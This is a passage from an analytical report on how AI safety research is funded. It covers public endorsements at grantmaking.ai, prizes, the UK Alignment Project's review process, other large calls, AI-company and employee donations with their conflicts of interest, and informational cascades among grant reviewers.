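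The wider public's influence is much harder to see. Manifund's summary doesn't count public endorsements or separate the commenters' regrants from the reviewers' grants. Its average is just $1 million divided by 33. If the $1 million includes the $100,000 set aside for commenters, they chose where up to a tenth of the money went. They could influence the rest only by persuading the reviewers, and the totals don't show how often they did.

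How much a public endorsement should count depends on who gives it and why. Suppose 6% of applications deserve funding, and a knowledgeable reader endorses 60% of those and 10% of the rest.

| What the reviewer learns | Chance that the project deserves funding |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6% |
| One knowledgeable reader endorses it | 28% |
| Two endorse it independently | 70% |
| One endorses it and another copies the endorsement | 28% |
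| A friend endorses it, and would have done so anyway | 6% |
| One knowledgeable reader studies it and declines to endorse it | 3% |

Two honest, independent endorsements can make a proposal that seemed unlikely to succeed worth funding, but a second endorser who only follows the first adds no information. The number of endorsers doesn't show whether they judged the proposal independently. A short explanation from each endorser helps, because someone who has found something new in the proposal can say what it is.

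The bottom row matters for unknown researchers. The site has hundreds of proposals and most visitors will have opened only a few, so a proposal without endorsements has probably had few readers. Reviewers who treat a lack of endorsements as rejection would halve the proposal's chances without good reason.

The team published a retrospective on 14 August. According to Manifund, they had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle their plans. Before the launch they had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the round went well, but by 1 November they had not announced another. One donor had paid for the whole trial and a monthly round would need many more, so the lack of a second round doesn't mean the trial failed. Other projects may also have made a second round less urgent. Lightcone Commons, which opened the same summer, now takes in applications from grantmaking.ai,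 so a proposal that failed in July could be considered again by other evaluators and much richer donors.

### The objections at launch

The organisers themselves raised some of the clearest objections. When a reader asked how carefully they had analysed the downsides of a public profile for everyone in the field, one organiser replied that poor reviews could steer money to harmful projects, public criticism could hurt people, and the site could encourage popularity contests and gaming. The organiser thought all of these "manageable with effort and iteration". That hope was reasonable for a $1 million experiment, but it didn't really answer the objections.

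The design gave decent protection against a popularity contest because votes did not allocate the main budget. An applicant who recruited 50 friends still had to convince the reviewers. The $100,000 was at greater risk of gaming, since public comments could win money from it. The published totals don't show whether anyone tried. One round was also a limited test, because people had only about a month to learn what the site rewarded. Applicants would have far more reason to trade endorsements on a platform that paid out $1 million every month.

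The organisers hadn't decided how to handle negative comments, which they thought could be useful but risky. They considered having an AI system check the comments or showing them only to verified funders. The launch terms suggest they moved somewhat towards privacy. The earlier post had promised that all applications, reviews and decisions would be public, but by the launch, applicants could keep sensitive details private, and donors could contact the team for access to private comments from reviewers and other funders.

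This was probably the right choice for the people concerned, since a junior researcher has little to gain from publicly calling a senior colleague's project weak. But if praise is public and much of the criticism is private, ordinary readers can't distinguish a project with five supporters and five critics from one with five supporters and no critics. Donors can if they ask for the private comments. The site then partly recreates the private conversations it was meant to replace, although new donors can get access to them more easily.

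A commenter named Ethan worried about herding, with reviewers possibly being swayed by the earliest comments or by famous names. He suggested collecting their opinions privately, then checking how they changed after public discussion. An organiser replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round.

The team missed an opportunity by not hiding the scores until all three reviewers had entered theirs. This would have taken almost no effort, and the team could then have measured how often the reviewers agreed before they talked. If Kidd could see that Leech had rated a project highly, their two endorsements may be little more informative than one. Broad agreement among the three could mean that a project was clearly good or that two of them followed the third. The round's results don't show how large this effect was, though controlled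 experiments on visible popularity give some idea of how large it can be.

### Votes and comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Much public endorsement in AI safety happens on discussion sites, long before anyone applies for a grant. On LessWrong, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users with high standing count for more. The Alignment Forum, a closely linked site for technical work, is smaller and restricts its membership. The grantmaking.ai team wanted to collect opinions from LessWrong and the effective altruism community in one place where donors could use them.

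A score is a crude summary of these opinions. The round's announcement reached 59 points on LessWrong and 56 on the EA Forum. Because votes have different weights, 59 points could come from many new users or far fewer long-standing ones. Voters might have liked the plan, the writing, or the prospect of $1 million in grants. A technical result that only a dozen people can follow also tends to score lower than a readable opinion piece, even if it is far more useful.

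When discussing forums, grantmakers have talked more about people's writing than their scores. For example, Habryka supported Alex Turner's 2019 grant partly because of how Turner had learned in public, which a vote total would not have shown.

Habryka's team has since warned, on the Lightcone Commons site, that there are very few reliable signs of a good grant and even fewer that are hard to game. The warning applies to forum votes, which are easy to collect, and people will write posts to win them once they affect funding. Votes are probably most useful for helping a grantmaker notice someone. After that, the grantmaker should learn more from spending an hour on the person's three best posts, including the objections in the comments and the author's replies, than from any score.

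This is fairly good for unknown researchers, because anyone can post on LessWrong without knowing a grantmaker, and a careful reply to a critic stays visible for years. It works less well for people whose research is sensitive, who write poor English, or who would rather spend the time on research.

### Prizes for finished work

A funder can avoid much of the guesswork by paying for research after it is done. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages at Lightcone Infrastructure, does this and also makes ordinary grants. It supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people.

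| 2026 award | Amount | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, first round | $132,000 | Eight of more than 100 applicants, over email |
| Prizes, July | $27,000 | For existing work |
| Prizes, 30 September | $48,000 | For existing work |
| Total so far | $207,000 | |

The fund had promised at least $200,000 for the year. It hopes to add more than $60,000 in prizes in December, and it is moving its second grant round onto Lightcone Commons. First-round grants averaged $16,500, and fewer than 8% of applicants got one, so the odds were not much better than at grantmaking.ai.

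A prize judge can read the research itself, so references matter less. Reputation can count against a candidate, as it did when Harms passed over Wentworth. But the judge still has to come across the work, which is easier if people are already discussing it.

The bigger drawback is that a prize doesn't support researchers while they do the work. Weinberg describes a scheme for paying afterwards in which funders were to value a finished success like a proposal, adjusted for the proposal's chance of succeeding. If a funder would pay $10,000 in advance for a project with a one in four chance of success, it should pay $40,000 for the same project once it has succeeded. Over four such projects, the funder expects to spend $40,000 either way. But grants give each researcher $10,000, while prizes on average give one of them $40,000 and the other three nothing.

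Weinberg was discussing an impact market, which tries to solve this by letting investors pay the costs in advance in return for a share of any later award. The investors have to pick winners, and they may be no better at it than grantmakers. In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, Austin Chen judged the finished projects from a forecasting round and found that three accounted for almost all the value. He recalled thinking at the proposal stage that OPTIC was very promising, that the people behind Manifolio would never finish anything, and that Base Rate Times looked like a scam or far too grandiose. He thought the investors, himself included, had not been very good at choosing the winners.

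That is one person's memory of a handful of projects, but it is a reason to be cautious about endorsements of proposals, including those from the three reviewers at grantmaking.ai. The team could check its reviewers' endorsements with little effort, because the 33 grantees have to report their progress in public and some of the other 58 endorsed projects will probably find money elsewhere. In a year or two, someone who hasn't seen the original comments could score what all these projects produced, then compare the scores with what the reviewers and the public said in July 2026.

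## The UK Alignment Project and other calls judged by expert review

The Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches serious risks from AI. It has held one round, in 2025. The application form did not ask for references, and experts judged applications against five published criteria.

The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had over £27 million (about $36 million), slightly more than SFF recommended in all of 2025. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute also names Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia as backers. OpenAI says its money did not influence how the institute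 chose projects, and only let the institute fund more projects that had already passed review.

The late money allowed many more proposals to be funded. If 60 projects share £27 million, the average grant is £450,000. At that size, the original £15 million would have funded about 33 projects, so a proposal that the reviewers ranked 50th would have been rejected.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* aims to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try. The institute sorted its research questions by academic discipline so that an economist or a cryptographer could go straight to the relevant ones. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, posted on LessWrong, concentrates on areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". Coefficient's 2025 list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already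 knew, so a theorist with little chance of funding there had a better chance with the Alignment Project.

### From more than 800 applications to 60 grants

For the first form, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed up to five earlier pieces of work by themselves and their collaborators. The institute checked eligibility, and its own experts, called Research Sponsors, reviewed the eligible applications.

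The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Shortlisted applicants then had three to four weeks to develop a full proposal with a sponsor, who advised on methods, risks and costs. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals and funded 60, or 59% of the shortlist and under 7.5% of all applications.

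Sponsors do not sit on the final panel. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) cites "advocacy bias" as the reason, since sponsors might favour proposals they had helped to write. This is sensible, but it protects only the applicants who reach the panel. The sponsors were the reviewers at the first stage, which eliminated about seven in eight applicants.

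The first stage was also fast. The institute planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September, a week after the deadline. If twenty sponsors had shared 800 applications over the five working days in between, each would have read eight a day. Some applications will have arrived earlier and the schedule may have slipped, but very few people probably read most of the applications, and they probably read them quickly.

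An application had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (clear, usable outputs) and the team's ability to deliver. This requirement is harder on unusual ideas than it looks, as an invented example shows. The percentages are each proposal's chance of passing, and the last column assumes that the five judgements are independent.

| Proposal | Relevance | Feasibility | Innovation | Actionability | Team | All five |
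|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid extension of known work | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| Original but uncertain idea | 90% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 90% | 29% |

The original idea has half the chance of the solid one, because excellence on one criterion can't make up for doubts about another. A very high score could offset a middling one under the Long-Term Future Fund's averaging, and one enthusiast at SFF could have funded the project. The rule may be less strict in practice, since the institute also told applicants that it judged the first forms "holistically", and individual backers could add their own scoring.

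The grants were large enough to justify a lot of work. The £27 million averaged about £34,000 ($45,000) for each of the 800 applications, compared with $1,700 at grantmaking.ai. A professor can spend several weeks on such an application while drawing a salary, but someone living on savings has to cover those weeks themselves.

### Publications, a host institution and a budget

The institute relies on a documented track record for much of what other funders learn from personal recommendations. It accepted preprints, patents and products as well as publications, which helps a programmer who has released a useful tool but never written a journal article. But when someone asked about career changers with little research experience, the institute replied that approval was less likely without evidence that they had successfully delivered work in the field.

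The host organisation provides a second kind of assurance. The institute signs its agreement with the host, pays the host and holds it responsible for any collaborators. The institute also checks the host's legal registration, its finances and the risk of fraud. The agreement ends if the researcher moves to another university.

The third part is the budget, which can include salaries, computing, travel and a share of office and administrative costs, but not training, lobbying or equipment mainly for use after the project. The institute says that asking for more does not lower an applicant's chances if the costs are justified. People who have written research budgets before, or whose university has an office to help them, have an advantage in justifying those costs.

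The institute picked three grants to illustrate the range of projects:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to act as little as possible on its own, checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One question is how letting a system remember or forget things could shape its behaviour.
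- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict and steer.

These grantees are probably more eminent than most, since the institute chose them for a public announcement. The Canadian awards show a similar pattern. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reports that all four went to Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation behind those chairs, also funded the awards. Two of the four recipients will receive $165,000 each for a year, one of them to apply statistics from other fields to failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. Having already passed a CIFAR selection is also a kind of endorsement, though the chair holders may well have had the best proposals.

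Bengio is also one of the fund's seven expert advisers, along with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and several professors. Their stated job is to guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing grants. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, but a grant to an adviser's own organisation is the kind of overlap that troubled the Long-Term Future Fund.

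### Applying without an institution

A person without an institution could apply, but the money would normally go to a host organisation. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* welcomes any "independent team worldwide", but the answers to applicants' questions require the lead applicant to have an employment contract with an eligible organisation. They also say that independent researchers will usually be paired with an organisation to receive and manage the grant, and that the institute may help with this case by case.

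Anyone who didn't want to depend on that help would have to arrange four things:

1. A host: A university, registered nonprofit or company must agree to sign the funding agreement and pass the checks.
2. An employment contract: It must last as long as the grant. PhD students usually lack one, so they can join a project but not lead it. A freelance consultant can also join someone else's project.
3. Permission: The applicant needs authority to start the application on the host's behalf, although the host's full internal approval can come later.
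4. Cash: The institute pays monthly in arrears, after progress reports, and makes an advance payment only in exceptional cases. On a £450,000 grant lasting a year, the host would spend about £37,500 a month before getting it back.

A fiscal sponsor that formally employs its researchers could probably provide the first three, but the fourth requires reserves that small sponsors may not have. At Ashgro's usual fee of 5–10%, the sponsor would charge £2,500 to £5,000 on the smallest grant, which is £50,000.

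That minimum, about $67,000, is another obstacle. It is well above the Long-Term Future Fund's usual average of $38,000, so someone who needed a modest salary for a few months would have had to design a bigger project. It is unclear how many unaffiliated people overcame these obstacles, because the institute announced the number of institutions and countries but not the number of independent researchers.

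The Alignment Project has no round open now. In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely in 2026. The institute does expect to run more academic grant programmes. According to its grants page, its earlier Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 and accepted applications only from academic institutions and nonprofits.

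### Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and AI Forge

Schmidt Sciences closed three AI safety calls in 2026. The largest awards were in its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, which offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million in another, over one to three years. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a listing on the effective altruism website, describes the programme as open to individual researchers anywhere. Its stated terms are more open to individuals than the Alignment Project's, but awards of this size suit a laboratory much better than one person.

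Another call covered the dangers of many AI systems interacting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* gives a 10% limit on indirect costs for Schmidt-funded projects. A fiscal sponsor's 10% fee would use up the whole allowance if it counts as an indirect cost.

Schmidt promised decisions on its trustworthy AI and interpretability calls by summer 2026. On 1 November, Manifund found no announced awards from either call, or from the multi-agent call, whose decisions were due in the autumn. Applicants may have heard privately. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt had not named a successor on its site. This may explain some of the delay.

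The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI. It began in 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the latest awards, which total more than $5 million and went to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. The recipients include universities, the nonprofit SecureBio and a private company. The success rate was at most 11% and the average award about $450,000. Manifund thinks the fund is winding down, since the fund has announced no grantees in 2026 and plans to spend what remains on narrow, urgent projects.

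AI Forge has the strictest eligibility rule. NSF's *AI Forge* describes a programme to make AI more reliable and secure for national security, developed with DARPA, the US military's research agency. Universities join a forum, and its administrator sends the call for proposals to members. The AI Forge site listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026 but no active projects. For an earlier request for information, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* limited each university to a single response authorised by its vice president for research, its provost or someone of similar rank, so even professors needed their university's endorsement to respond.

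| Programme | Who can receive money | Size of award | State on 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Universities, nonprofits and companies; individuals usually through a host | £50,000–£1M, occasionally more | 60 grants announced in February, five months after the first deadline; closed |
| Schmidt, trustworthy AI | Open worldwide, including to individuals | Up to $1M, or $1M–$5M | Closed in May; no awards announced |
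| Schmidt and partners, multi-agent safety | Open worldwide | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1M | Closed in August; no awards announced |
| AI Safety Fund | Recent recipients are all organisations | About $450,000 on average | Apparently winding down |
| AI Forge | US universities | About $1.5M over one year | Second call for abstracts due 6 November |

A six-month wait is harder for an independent researcher, who may have to take a job, than for an employed academic, who can carry on with other work. BlueDot's rapid grants usually take five days but are far smaller. Schmidt also offers up to three fellowships for 2027, at $160,000 each, which are better suited to individuals. Alignment is among the preferred subjects, and applications received by 15 December 2026 get priority.

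### Which outsiders formal review helps

Formal review is fairer to established researchers who don't know the AI safety community. The insiders Mowshowitz described at SFF had an advantage because they knew roughly what the evaluators wanted to hear. The Alignment Project published its criteria, answered applicants' questions in public, and refused to answer privately if that would give someone an unfair advantage. Sponsors then gave everyone on the shortlist the kind of advice that well-connected applicants get from friends. Economists and mathematicians won grants in a field where few of them had worked, which is good evidence that the approach reaches new people.

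Someone outside both academia and the AI safety community gains much less, because they can earn a good reputation on LessWrong without anyone's permission but need an employer to agree to hire them. Applications came from 42 countries and the winning projects from 8. Perhaps most of the good applications came from those 8, but the institute could settle this by publishing success rates by country and type of applicant.

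It could also test how much luck affected the results by having a second panel judge the same applications, as some studies of peer review have done. An official score isn't necessarily more accurate than a regrantor's hunch, even though it looks more objective.

Early ideas are the hardest to fund through formal calls. The Alignment Project was quite open to unusual topics, since it had no preference between theory and experiments and its agenda favoured neglected subjects. It was less open to unfinished plans, because applicants had to give methods, deliverables and a timetable in advance, and the institute pays by milestone. These requirements are reasonable for public money, but a researcher exploring a new problem may not know months ahead what they will have to deliver. ILIAD, a smaller funder of foundational alignment research, explicitly considers individuals outside academia and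 can help them develop a research plan, though it does not publish its grant sizes.

Joseph Bloom's 2023 grant through Manifund was less than half the Alignment Project's minimum, and he would have struggled to get funded under its rules. The software he released on that grant would have made his application much stronger.

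## Money from AI companies and their staff

OpenAI paid for part of the Alignment Project but says it did not influence which projects were chosen. Much larger sums from the AI industry are now headed to charity, mostly without passing through a government institute. They come as grants from the companies and from foundations that own company shares, and as gifts from employees and early investors. Most of these donors have more to give when an AI company does well, which is awkward for researchers whose job is to find fault with that company.

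### Grants from the companies

In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), the research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. These terms protect the results of funded work, but they do less to protect the choice of subject, and a team hoping for another grant still has a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI.

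Companies often fund only researchers who have an institution. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, announced $5 million for safety research in September, but it pays only researchers' institutions, which must be in the United States or Britain. It also excludes start-ups that sell AI training data. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised $250 million worth of computing, rather than cash, over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

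Anthropic's recent commitments mostly go to causes other than independent safety research. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area. Another $40 million went to Public First Action, a political group that advocates AI safeguards.

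### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $130 billion in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The foundation's programme closest to AI safety is AI resilience. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the programme's initial subjects as engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. Of these, only model safety is clearly about keeping AI systems under human control. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, and that the foundation now regards this as one part of a larger task.

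The sums are at very different stages:

- In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants.
- It expected to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the following year. By late September, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites, it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million.
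- It plans to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and medical research "in the years ahead", without a published timetable.

By early December no list of the AI resilience grants had appeared, and as of 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had no way to apply for AI safety funding. The foundation has disclosed more about its other grants. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names all 163 recipients of a $50 million community fund, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes several of the projects sharing $125 million for scientific data. The AI resilience team called itself "still small" in August, which may explain the delay. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the $130 million has reached independent researchers, or how much of it concerns model safety.

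A list would matter more here than at most funders. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate the safety of AI models, presumably including OpenAI's. If a damning evaluation cut the value of the foundation's stake by 1%, the loss would be $1.3 billion, ten times the AI resilience grants announced in June. The foundation could absorb that, and its staff may not think this way. But Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and was still working there when the foundation appointed him, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also announced that Anna Makanju, a former vice president of the company, would lead the foundation's work with civil society. A rule keeping people with ties to OpenAI out of decisions about its evaluators would help.

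### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. Canelakes divides the donations that may follow into several pools, all in stock.

| Source | Estimated value | How firm it is | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B at the 23 November price of $87.64 | Anthropic has contributed the shares | No timetable |
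| Shares pledged by employees | $23B at $95 a share | TechCrunch's estimate of what staff have pledged | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53B at $95 a share | TechCrunch's estimate under the company's matching rules | Probably no sooner than the staff gifts |
| Pledges by the seven co-founders | $112B at the $83 offer price | Not legally binding | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

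The shares in the top three rows change value too quickly for a charity to plan a budget around them. TechCrunch added them up and got about $156 billion at $95 a share. They were worth about $144 billion on 23 November. By 4 December the price had risen to about 45% above the offer price, and the shares would have been worth nearly $200 billion.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may do little for AI safety research. The fund holds 5% of Anthropic, and Anthropic's board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic decides what it pays for. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company does its safety research internally, and suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. It develops the example of helping workers whom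 AI displaces, and rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

The staff money looks more promising. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the donation scheme. For each share pledged, the company adds three for longer-serving staff and one for newer staff. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives the number of employees as 5,300. On those figures, the average participant has pledged nearly $9 million and would direct about $29 million including the match, though individual amounts must vary enormously.

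Much of this money will probably pass through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that generally give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later. The funds have no annual payout requirement, so money can legally stay in them for years before reaching any researcher. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, which provides these accounts for Anthropic staff, expects younger donors to give quickly. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have a reason to hurry.

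The pledges from Anthropic's founders are the least certain. They have promised to give away 80% of their personal shares, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the shares or when. Giving the shares away would not end their control of the company. According to the same filing, a special share with no right to profits gives the founders' joint company 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although a separate trust elects a majority of the board. A researcher paid by a founder's foundation would therefore still be taking money from someone who runs the company.

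Early investors are a third source. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They have not named the nonprofit.

### How much might reach AI safety

Nobody has published a credible estimate of the share of this money that will go to AI safety. The most widely quoted forecast, by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, is that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving across all causes. Many donors may prefer malaria nets or animal welfare, and some may change their minds.

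Even a small share would change the field, though. Suppose the employees' money and the company's match total $70 billion, donors pay out a tenth of it each year, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety. That would be $700 million a year, over a third of what all the funders in the opening table expect to give in 2026. Under different but equally defensible assumptions, the figure could be $50 million or several billion.

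FTX's promised grants vanished in 2022. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) gives one reason to think money from AI company staff is safer. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would reclaim donations that employees had made from legitimately earned shares. That seems right for money already paid, but a researcher who resigns in January because of a gift expected in June is still at risk, since the donor's shares may have lost half their value by then.

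Kaufman also pointed out that if charities will soon have much more money, a donation now is worth more than the same donation later. Smaller donors who agree may give sooner, which would help researchers during the months when most Anthropic staff still can't sell their shares.

### Why busy donors rely on trusted names

An employee with $29 million to give could make about 690 grants of Manifund's average size. Spending five hours on each would take nearly two years of full-time work. The same money would cover sixteen grants of Coefficient's average size. Anyone with a demanding job at an AI company will be tempted to make the larger grants, or will ask someone else to choose.

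Mowshowitz expects new donors to put a lot of money into safe, easily explained choices and cautious intermediaries, and to miss small or unusual opportunities. He also thinks they will worry that friends will start treating them as a source of grants. Oliver Habryka adds that information about applicants is scattered and that applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves, so donors often turn to relatives or old friends. Both men were promoting Lightcone Commons, which they hope such donors will use, but their description is consistent with the numbers.

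Donors also commonly turn to professional advisers. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs strategies for wealthy donors and recommends grants to them. Most of the money it moves is through these recommendations, but it also runs its own funds. It expects donors who want advice to give at least $1 million a year, while its private funds accept those giving over $100,000. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Coefficient is recruiting donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and in October it appointed Joe Huston to oversee the growth of its advisory work.

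Advisers can spend weeks on a question that a donor would settle in an evening. But Longview finds projects through its own research and has no open call, so its staff have to notice an unknown researcher before any donor hears the idea. If several hundred employees use the same few advisers, their money may also depend on the same few recommendations. The Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors, but all their money came from one source. Anthropic's staff could come to include thousands of donors who rely on a handful of advisers, and their wealth also depends on a single share price.

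### One company's theory of safety

Some people in the field fear that Anthropic's view of how to make AI safe will become everyone's. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has argued for helping companies take more measures that reduce risk and "don't slow them down". A donor who agrees will readily fund alignment research, safety tests and workable company policies, but is less likely to fund a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI.

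Donations from AI company staff raise two problems that need different remedies. The first is conflict of interest, in which donors protect the company that made them rich or grantees avoid offending donors. The second is that even honest donors will lean towards Anthropic's approach when deciding what to fund, because people mostly join the company if they find that approach at least tolerable. Disclosure and recusal rules can reduce the first problem but do little about the second.

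The risk is greatest for organisations that check Anthropic's work. In February 2026 the company revised its policy for managing severe risks and recommended outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic's employees, many of whom have friends in AI safety, could become major donors to the kind of nonprofit that might do such reviews. A nonprofit that kept donated shares would have a financial interest in Anthropic. If it instead received cash from a donor-advised fund, it would have no formal financial interest, but its budget could still depend on employees of the company it was reviewing.

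Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because its staff "serve Anthropic's interests". A rejection alone doesn't prove this, since Coefficient may have thought the group's work ineffective. Transformer's article also shows how hard it is to find a disinterested judge, because Coefficient is the publication's main funder and Longview has given money to its publisher.

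The replies to these worries are partly convincing. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and strong critic of effective altruism, would like Anthropic's employees to spend money on improving their own industry because they know it best. These employees could spot a useless safety test faster than most foundation staff. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is also some evidence that the company doesn't only fund research it finds convenient, though the safeguards the group promotes may be ones Anthropic finds acceptable.

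Another reply is that AI safety already depends too much on one funder. Coefficient has asked for more donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Several hundred employees making their own choices would be an improvement. But if they hand the decisions to Coefficient, or to advisers who think as Coefficient does, the field will have more money and no more variety of opinion. So how these employees choose grants may matter more for independence than where they work.

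### Safeguards, and what they miss

The Astralis Foundation has the broadest rule. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. Its money comes from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates. This gives Astralis's grantees a simple answer to anyone who questions their funding. But Astralis must also turn away some of the richest and best-informed potential donors in the field. Astralis doesn't mention investors in AI companies in its stated rule.

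Coefficient's policy covers what it owns, not whom it accepts money from. When it and Good Ventures invest in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, by default they keep no stake and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient announced this in October 2026, and it is meant to keep its funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. According to the foundation, Coefficient expects to have made several hundred million dollars of these investments by the end of 2027.

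This arrangement is clever, because a malaria charity has little reason to interfere in AI policy. Some motive remains, since people who care about malaria will be pleased when the shares rise. Moskovitz and Tuna's older Anthropic stake went to the undisclosed nonprofit, and until the couple name it, outsiders can't check whether the stake's gains will pay for AI safety grants.

Grantees have rules too, and they vary widely. In March 2026 Transformer found the following:

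- The AI evaluator METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says it has usually been stricter than this in practice.
- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refuses money from companies that develop frontier AI and currently also from their employees.
- Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from the companies' staff.

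None of these rules covers employees who choose grants with other people's money. For example, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind directed more of Manifund's regranting in its 2025 cycle than anyone else. If people like him were banned, the field would lose some of its best judges, so it seems better to publish their reasons, as Manifund does, and have them step aside when a project concerns their employer.

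Unaffiliated researchers rarely have a formal policy on whose money they accept, and they may not know who first gave it if it has passed through a donor-advised fund and a regrantor. The source hardly matters for abstract theory, but someone testing Anthropic's or OpenAI's claims about its own models has good reason to ask where the money came from, get a written guarantee of the right to publish, and prefer a grant paid in full at the start to one that the donor can decline to renew halfway through the project.

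## What experiments show about reviewers, reputation and social influence

Evaluators at SFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai often know who already supports a project before they decide on it. Knowing this can help them avoid mistakes, but it can also lead them all to make the same mistake. There seem to be no published experiments on AI safety funders, so the best evidence comes from studies of public research funders, an academic journal, a music website and small businesses in India.

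### How sensible reviewers copy a mistake

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, showed that people can copy each other into an error even when everyone reasons well. In their model, people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not what they knew. A cascade starts when a person's best choice is to follow the earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence.

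Suppose half of projects are good and half are bad. Reviewers judge a project one after another, and each one's private evidence is right 70% of the time. Each reviewer sees the earlier verdicts and, when the evidence on both sides balances exactly, follows their own evidence.

1. The first reviewer has only their own evidence and follows it.
2. The second reviewer does the same. If their evidence contradicts the first verdict, the two cancel out, and they go with their own.
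3. If the first two both endorse the project, the third knows that both had favourable evidence. Even if the third reviewer's own evidence is unfavourable, it is outnumbered two to one, and the project still has a 70% chance of being good. The third reviewer endorses it.
4. The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have endorsed the project in any case, so the third endorsement adds nothing. The fourth faces the same choice as the third and also endorses, as does everyone afterwards.

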